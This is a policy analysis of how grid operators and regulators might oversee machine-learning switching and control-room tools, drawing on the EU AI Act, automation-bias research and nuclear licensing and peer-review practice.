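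Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk and advises companies to have people review its recommendations and to fit it into the existing NERC framework. EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative may produce a more detailed method for assessing AI risk. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes plans for a list of failure modes and autonomy levels, templates for documenting risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. The founding members include NERC and PJM, as well as Microsoft and NVIDIA, which sell AI products and would benefit from an assessment that is easy to pass.

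### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, but its main duties on human oversight cover only the systems it classes as high-risk, including AI intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies* goes further than the Act by inferring a duty of human oversight from grids' status as critical infrastructure.

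Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is working badly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The company must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and inform affected workers before introducing it. A TSO that builds a tool for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

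A TSO certificate is good evidence that an operator understands the grid, but it may predate the tool. To meet Article 26, the TSO would have to teach its operators how the tool fails, which it could add at its yearly training review. It may be harder to show that operators have the authority to overrule the tool, because even if they are formally allowed to, they have a good reason not to if managers question every rejected recommendation.

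None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The 2024 text exempted most systems already in use when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If that exemption carries over to the new date, a TSO could start using a tool before then and keep it outside these duties for years. If the TSO retrained the model, it would have to decide whether that was a significant change.

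### Whether a tool that only recommends is a safety component

Under Article 3 of the 2024 text, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, which helps interpret the Act but creates no duties, describes a narrower group of systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure.

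A pressure monitor like the one in that example may only inform a person, so a tool can qualify without acting on equipment. Excluding a tool because an operator makes the final decision would also be circular, since human oversight is one of the duties that classification imposes.

Whether a next-day switching tool such as GridOptions is a safety component depends on what happens when it suggests a bad plan. An overloaded line can start a cascade that ends in a blackout, which endangers people who rely on electric medical equipment. But if the operator runs each plan through the usual security analysis, a bad plan should fail that check hours before anyone switches a line. In that case, the tool mainly saves money on redispatch and is probably not a safety component.

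A tool that recommends load shedding during an emergency probably is one, because its purpose is to prevent a collapse and the operator may have no time to check the recommendation independently. A forecast that sets how much reserve the operator holds might also qualify, but a price forecast is very unlikely to.

Article 6 also exempts a system on the high-risk list from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does only preparatory work and does not materially influence a decision. Software that sorts old outage reports could meet this test. A tool that recommends a switching plan would be unlikely to, because its purpose is to influence the decision. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning.

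Research papers sometimes call congestion management "high-risk", as *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* does, but the term there describes the engineering problem, not the legal classification. With the duties more than a year away, a cautious TSO could design its real-time tools as if Articles 14 and 26 applied, which would cost less than rebuilding them later.

### How people respond to wrong advice

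Human oversight helps only if operators catch bad recommendations. Few experiments measure how often grid operators do this. In one study of GridOptions, all of its users took part, though they were probably a small group, since few people plan a TSO's next-day switching. They rated the tool highly on almost every measure of user experience, but this is weak evidence that they would notice a bad plan.

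AI4REALNET may produce better data, of which error rates for wrong advice would be the most useful. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes the project's test plan, which has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios across power grids, railways and air traffic control. The plan includes simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, and ways to measure operators' workload and trust. The project's February slides list human-in-the-loop testing aligned with the AI Act among its aims (AI4REALNET, 2026).

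Until then, the closest evidence comes from other fields. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with software that diagnosed faults. Many checked its diagnoses too little, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a false one. Participants who had seen the software fail during training checked more carefully, but this did not eliminate the risk.

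Acceptance can also depend on whether advice matches the operator's own approach. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) recorded how 16 air traffic controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft. They later showed each controller what was described as a machine's advice but was either a replay of the controller's own solution or a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often. Operators might therefore be more likely to accept advice from a grid tool that imitates their habits, even if the advice is no better.

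Medicine provides a more recent error rate. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Their accuracy improved overall with AI, but the researchers measured a 7 percent rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice made experts abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites two other studies, one that found people relied more on automation when rushed and one that found they relied on it less.

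Whether a study finds automation bias depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used online gig workers, who had little reason to check the advice. Three gave experts tasks from their real jobs and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. These counts are approximate, because the survey's breakdown of the first group adds up to ten studies. The pattern is encouraging for control rooms, where operators know the work and are responsible for the results, unless the volume of advice leaves them as hurried as the gig workers.

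A more accurate tool does not necessarily lead to fewer mistakes. The expected number of wrong actions is:

recommendations × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones accepted

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 2 percent are wrong, and operators accept 30 percent of the wrong ones. They will carry out six bad actions. If developers halve the error rate to 1 percent, but operators come to trust the tool and accept 70 percent of its errors, the number rises to seven. A company that measures only the tool's accuracy would record this change as an improvement.

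The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, and that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An operator who sees a tool succeed for six months before its first error may find it hard to start checking its advice. TSOs that run simulator exercises in which the tool gives wrong advice could start them before the tool goes live and record how many operators accept the advice.

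One session would be too small a test. If 24 operators each saw one wrong recommendation and all of them rejected it, the company could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of accepting wrong recommendations was below about 12 percent. Repeating the exercise with different faults each year would narrow that range and show whether operators check less as they get used to the tool.

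## Whether nuclear-style licensing suits AI in grid control

Grid companies largely decide for themselves whether a machine-learning tool is good enough for their control rooms and whether their operators can use it safely. In the nuclear industry, outsiders help decide both. "Nuclear-style licensing" could mean any of four practices, and a grid regulator could adopt one without the others.

| Practice | What it checks | Nuclear example | Nearest grid equivalent |
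|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing the person | Whether an operator can do the job | The NRC's operator license | A certificate from NERC or a TSO |
| Approving the tool | Whether the equipment works and fails safely | The NRC's review of Limerick's protection system | A reliability coordinator's review of a remedial action scheme |
| Validating person and tool together | Whether a crew performs well enough with the tool | Integrated system validation | None required |
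| Peer review by the industry | How well a company's practices compare with the best | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The North American Transmission Forum |

An operator and a tool that each pass their own checks may still do badly together. Suppose the operator has an excellent exam record and the tool gives good advice 98 percent of the time. If the screen shows the recommended switching but hides its effect on voltage, the operator cannot spot the 2 percent of advice that is bad. Only a test of both together would find this problem.

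### Why grid companies might borrow from nuclear practice

Few authors have argued for or against these practices for grid operators in particular, so most of the arguments here are inferences from the rules or extensions of writing about other kinds of AI.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably. A switching tool does one job in a known control room, so only the speed of change is much of a problem in grid control. Hatz also argues that a comparison can be useful when it shows that a policy would not transfer.

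One reason for outside checks is that a grid company does not bear the full cost of a blackout. Suppose electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour and customers lose $5,000 for every megawatt-hour they go without. A blackout that leaves 10,000 megawatt-hours undelivered would cost the company $500,000 in sales and its customers $50 million. Fines and lawsuits may narrow the gap, but the company still has less reason to pay for testing than its customers would like.

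Operators also cannot learn on the job how to handle rare emergencies. If a control room comes close to a cascading failure once every ten years and six crews share the shifts, each crew would face one about every 60 years. Most operators would retire without having seen the tool's advice in the situation where it matters most. Simulator exercises are the only practical way to find out how they would respond to it.

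The third argument is that examiners should be independent. A manager who spent two years choosing a tool will find it hard to conclude that operators work better without it. An outside examiner who did not choose the tool and does not have to staff next week's shifts can more easily fail the tool or a crew.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A reactor's equipment stays in much the same arrangement from month to month, and its technical specifications limit the exceptions, but a grid's layout changes daily as companies take lines out for maintenance. If 20 lines can each be in or out of service, there are more than a million possible layouts, and a tool that works well in the layouts an examiner tested may fail in another. The many grid companies also have their own networks and software, so approval at one would be little evidence that the tool works at another.

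Learned tools change quickly too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) looks to clinical research and aviation for models of independent evaluation, but warns that audits done before deployment are hard to keep current because AI changes so fast. A vendor that retrained its switching model every three months would produce 13 new versions during a review as long as Limerick's. The paper also notes that people disagree about what an AI evaluation should measure. This matters less for switching tools, because engineers can calculate whether an action relieved the overload and kept the voltage within limits.

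The cost of a full review could easily outweigh the benefit. If a tool saved a company $2 million a year in redispatch and the review cost $10 million, the company would need five years to recover the money, and many would not bother. Delay also reduces safety if the tool is good, because operators have to manage without it in the meantime.

A license might also give people more confidence than it should. A manager could cite the operator's license and the tool's approval even after the vendor had replaced the version used to train the operator and test the tool. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws a related lesson for advanced AI from the nuclear industry, which is that rules should reward companies for dealing with new risks and not for superficially following set procedures.

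The NRC also has no AI-specific regulations that the grid could copy. Steve Saunders criticizes their absence in a Fierce Network op-ed, *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, though he relies heavily on unnamed experts.

Finally, licensing may not work as well without the practices that accompany it in the nuclear industry. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe operation of today's reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, training, accreditation, safety culture and government oversight. A grid regulator that adopted only the license, the most visible part of this system, would leave out most of these.

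### One switching tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a company buys a machine-learning tool to help operators handle overloads in real time. ERCOT expects software of this kind to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions. The tool recommends which circuit breakers to open or close. An operator accepts or rejects each recommendation and does the switching. The vendor retrains the model every three months.

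The first two groups in the table follow current rules, except where a date shows otherwise. The nuclear-style process is hypothetical and adapts the requirements that Limerick and its operators must meet.

| Rules and subject | Evidence required | Who decides | What a model update triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC: tool | Cybersecurity checks, but normally nothing on the quality of its advice | The company | Authorization of the new software and a security check |
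| NERC: operator | A NERC certificate, and proof of ability on any listed task the tool changes | NERC for the certificate, the company for the task | Verification within six months if a listed task changes |
| NERC: both together | No crew test | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU: tool | A yearly check that operating tools are still appropriate, plus AI Act documents from December 2027 if the tool is high-risk | The TSO, and the provider under the AI Act | A new AI Act assessment if the update is a substantial modification |
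| EU: operator | A TSO certificate and training in the tools used at work | The TSO | A training review at once if the TSO considers the change significant, otherwise within a year |
| EU: both together | No crew test | Nobody | Nothing |
| Nuclear-style: tool | Test results, an analysis of failures and a backup | The regulator | A screening by the company, and the regulator's approval for larger changes |
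| Nuclear-style: operator | Training and a simulator test that includes the tool | The regulator | Training before the new version goes live |
| Nuclear-style: both together | Realistic scenarios with trained crews, some with wrong advice | The regulator, using the company's results | A repeat of the scenarios the update could affect |

Under NERC's rules, the company could start using the tool after finishing its security checks, and its operators would not need new certificates. Rules on the quality of analysis would apply if the company also used the tool in its real-time assessments, which it must make at least every 30 minutes. The next assessment would probably reveal a bad switching action, but it could come almost 30 minutes later.

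A retrained model would get a similar check. *AI in the Control Room*, from HSI, which sells operator training, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for AI that updates often. It suggests that utilities decide who approves a model and how to track its updates. This is sensible, but security staff could follow the advice and still install a version that gives worse recommendations.

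A European TSO would have to train its operators on the tool but could leave their certificates unchanged. If the tool counted as a safety component, the AI Act would later also require risk management and technical documentation.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure assesses its own compliance, so no outside body would normally approve a grid-control tool. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor might claim this exemption for quarterly retraining, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that changes only when engineers release a new version.

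Under a nuclear-style process, the company would first show the regulator how the tool behaves when its inputs are wrong or unfamiliar. The Southwest Research Institute's advice to the NRC would be a good starting point. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute advises that AI systems should detect inputs very different from their training data, flag anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading. For a switching tool, a conventional power-flow program could simulate each recommendation and block any that would overload another line.

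The company would then train its crews, test them with the tool on a simulator, and send the results to the regulator before going live. This process would provide far better evidence than either current regime requires, but it would be unworkable if every quarterly update had to go through all of it again.

### Testing crews with the tool

Site-specific simulator testing would transfer well from reactor licensing to AI in grid control. European TSOs already need a simulator with a detailed model of their own network, so they could add the AI tool to it and include the tool in their assessments. The cost would be higher for smaller North American companies, since NERC requires only some of them to use a simulator.

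A model that the vendor trained on similar simulations may perform better in the simulator than it would on the real grid. Instructors should therefore corrupt some of the data and insert wrong recommendations themselves, because waiting for the tool to make a mistake would take too long.

Integrated system validation would also work for AI in grid control, but it is worth the expense only for tools that advise operators in real time. With a next-day planning tool, the usual security analysis has time to find a bad plan.

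Suppose six crews each run 12 scenarios. The tool gives good advice in eight, gives wrong advice in two and is unavailable in the other two. Each crew also runs comparable scenarios without the tool. The crews clear overloads in an average of five minutes with the tool and nine without it, but they accept its wrong advice in three of 12 cases. The company should decide before the test how many such errors it will tolerate, because once it sees the time saved, it will be tempted to excuse them.

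An outsider should watch at least some of the scenarios, as NRC staff did at Limerick. A reliability coordinator could do this in North America, and a neighboring TSO or the national regulator could do it in Europe. These observers would need training in the tool, but training them would cost much less than creating a new licensing agency.

### Controlling updates without stopping them

Change control is probably the practice grid companies need most, because their present rules do the least to address a model that changes after operators have learned to use it. The process would have to be much faster than a license amendment. The NRC's rule for plant changes is a useful example because it lets a company make smaller changes itself and requires agency review only for larger ones.

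A grid company could approve a retrained model itself if the new version used the same inputs, recommended the same kinds of action and passed a fixed set of test cases. A version that could also recommend disconnecting power stations would need a new crew test. The company should not show the test cases to the vendor, which might otherwise train the model to pass them.

The company should compare more than the two versions' total scores, because the new version can fail less often overall and still fail cases the old one handled. Suppose the old version failed 20 of 1,000 test cases and the new one fails only 15. If both fail the same five cases, the new version has fixed 15 old failures and added 10 new ones. Operators may rely on the tool in those 10 situations because it used to work there, and they have learned to distrust it in the 15 it now handles. Before the new version goes live,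 the company should review each new failure and tell operators about any they might meet.

A grid company should also keep the previous version of its software ready to use. It can usually restore old software in minutes, whereas a reactor owner would need an outage to put its old protection equipment back. That makes some risks from updates easier to accept on the grid than in a reactor.

### Counting on the operator only when there is time

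The NRC credits human action only when a company can show a time margin, and this practice would transfer to grid control with almost no change. It requires a simulator and timing measurements that include slower crews, but no new regulator or operator license.

Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes before it has to disconnect. The operator needs four minutes to check the tool's recommendation and three to do the switching, which leaves eight to spare. The company can reasonably count on the operator to catch a bad recommendation.

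If a storm causes three such overloads at once and one operator handles them one at a time, the last will not be resolved until minute 21, six minutes too late. The company would have to add staff, run the lines further below their limits before storms, or have a conventional program check every recommendation automatically.

### Matching the requirements to the consequences

Grading requirements by the consequences of failure would transfer well to AI in grid control, and it would make the other practices more practical to apply. A tool that recommends load shedding needs crew tests, strict change control and a measured time margin, while one that sorts old outage reports needs little more than ordinary software testing.

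Utilities are already working on grades of this kind. The risk framework planned for EPRI's SAFERai.power initiative includes use-case tiers, according to T&D World. The initiative's founding members include Duke Energy and Pacific Gas and Electric, which run both reactors and transmission lines, so they have worked under both sets of rules.

A company that chooses the tier for its own tool has a reason to choose a low one. NERC's auditors or European regulators could reduce this problem by checking a sample of these choices, including some that put tools in the lowest tier.

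The consequences may also extend beyond one company. Suppose ten neighboring utilities use the same vendor's tool and install the same update in the same week. An error that one utility could easily manage might lead all ten to make bad switching decisions during the same storm. This resembles the common-cause failures that worried Limerick's designers, but here the identical copies are in different companies. Grading each control room separately would not account for this shared risk. Utilities could reduce it by staggering their updates.

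### Individual licenses from a regulator

Of the features of nuclear licensing, individual licenses issued by the regulator have the weakest case for adoption in grid control. NERC already examines grid operators independently and can revoke their certificates. Its certification does not include a test on the operator's own network and tools, but a regulator could require one without issuing licenses.

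Another problem with licensing operators is that the model they use may be replaced after three months, even though their knowledge of voltage lasts for years. Unless the license required new training after each important update, it would not show that its holder could use the current version.

Personal liability could make automation bias worse. An operator who follows the tool and causes an outage can tell an investigator that the approved software recommended it, an excuse that isn't available to an operator who rejects good advice. If operators could lose their licenses over a mistake, some would accept doubtful recommendations to protect themselves.

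Licensing would also face legal obstacles. NERC's reliability standards bind companies, so federal licenses for individuals would probably need an act of Congress. The EU would have to amend the System Operation Guideline and decide who examines candidates in each country and language.

The best argument for licenses is that they give operators a status their employer cannot easily take away. A licensed operator may find it easier to refuse a manager who wants the tool's advice followed without checks. But the American nuclear license ends when the operator leaves the company, so it offers limited protection. A company rule against punishing operators who reject the tool's advice in good faith would protect them more directly, if auditors checked whether managers obeyed it.

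### How the nuclear industry reviews itself

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

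INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry, its executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. It collects the same performance data from every station and sends teams to review the stations. When a team finds a serious gap, it documents the causes and works with the station to close it. INPO also reports on events at one plant so that others can avoid them. The World Association of Nuclear Operators runs similar reviews internationally, and its *Peer review* describes the teams as independent and from outside the organization they visit.

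INPO's accreditation of training programs is directly linked to operator licensing. Its accrediting board renews the accreditation of utilities' programs every six years. Five members decide each case, and three of them must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks every year that the process meets the purpose of its training rule. Grid regulators could use a similar arrangement for training on AI tools, with industry experts judging the courses and the regulator reviewing their process.

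INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but utilities now also have a financial reason to cooperate with it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), so a utility that wants this insurance has to join INPO even though membership is formally voluntary.

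### What is known about INPO's effect

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) credits accreditation, inspections, shared data and insurance discounts with greatly improving safety culture, and notes that serious incidents have declined sharply. But the improvement had several possible causes. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, lists the utilities' own culture, a strong NRC, INPO and the NRC's greater use of risk information. Since every American nuclear utility joined INPO, researchers have no similar group of non-members to compare with members.

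Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that found INPO led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is probably Khan's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998). Khan modeled how information moves through the industry and linked that model to an existing computer model of a utility. The simulation shows how INPO could improve performance, but it depends on its assumptions and cannot measure how much INPO actually improved it.

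INPO's recent figures are also encouraging, but INPO reported them itself. Place said that just under 70 percent of stations were in the category that needs the least attention, against a target of 90 percent by 2030. INPO also aims to halve consequential events, which it regards as warnings of more serious ones, over the ten years from 2020. Place said the industry had beaten its target every year.

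Peer review can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had prevented the damage.

INPO finds many problems and shares a lot of information, so it has probably made American reactors safer, though nobody can say by how much.

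### The grid's counterpart

The North American Transmission Forum does similar work for transmission companies. It started with 16 members in 2006 and grew to 74, according to T&D World's *Grid*. Those 74 members represented about 80 percent of the high-voltage line mileage in the United States and Canada and about 90 percent of peak demand. The article is undated, so membership may have changed.

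For each peer review, about 20 people, mostly experts from other members, spend a week at the host company. They recommend improvements and pick out good practices that other members could copy. T&D World's *Tackling Today's Reliability Challenges* says the Forum aims for excellence, whereas mandatory standards ensure an adequate level of reliability.

There appears to be no public study of whether the Forum reduces the number or size of its members' outages. Such a study would be difficult, since companies that choose to join may already be better run, and large cascading failures are too rare to compare. A smaller study could test whether members that had a review made fewer switching errors in the following two years than members still waiting for one.

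It is also uncertain whether a grid body could have as much influence as INPO. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the fragile public trust that all nuclear companies share, and the constant threat of government action. Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, asks in the subtitle of *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why self-regulation works there and "Why Can't It Be Replicated?"

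The public could turn against nuclear power after one accident, but nobody is likely to abolish transmission grids after a blackout. Grid companies have a different reason to watch one another, because a mistake at one can cut power to its neighbors' customers within seconds, so the Forum's members have a strong interest in each other's switching tools. But no insurer appears to require Forum membership as a condition of coverage, so the Forum has less power over a company that ignores its advice.

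### Peer review for AI tools

Peer review would transfer better than most nuclear practices because the grid already has a body that does it. Reviewers could watch a crew handle wrong advice from a machine learning tool, read the log of rejected recommendations, and ask how the company approved the tool's last three updates. They could also compare companies that use the same tool. If operators at one company reject 20 percent of its recommendations and those at another reject 1 percent, the second company may have a better model of its network, or its operators may have stopped checking the recommendations.

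The Forum could be especially useful for sharing failures. A company that finds a dangerous error in its switching tool may not want to publish it, but could use the Forum to warn every other user confidentially before the next storm.

Peer review should add to government oversight, not replace it. When a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman wanted any such body in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise see an important role for voluntary bodies in AI safety, but make recommendations to national regulators as well as to the industry. Regulators may rely too much on peer review. Nieh has justified plans to reduce the NRC's inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety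 culture.

Voluntary bodies also have trouble recruiting newcomers. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal program for new reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers, although several others said they might join. AI vendors are newcomers to the grid and have little reason to tell one customer about a failure at another. Utilities could change that by refusing to buy a switching tool unless the contract requires the vendor to report serious errors to everyone who uses the tool.
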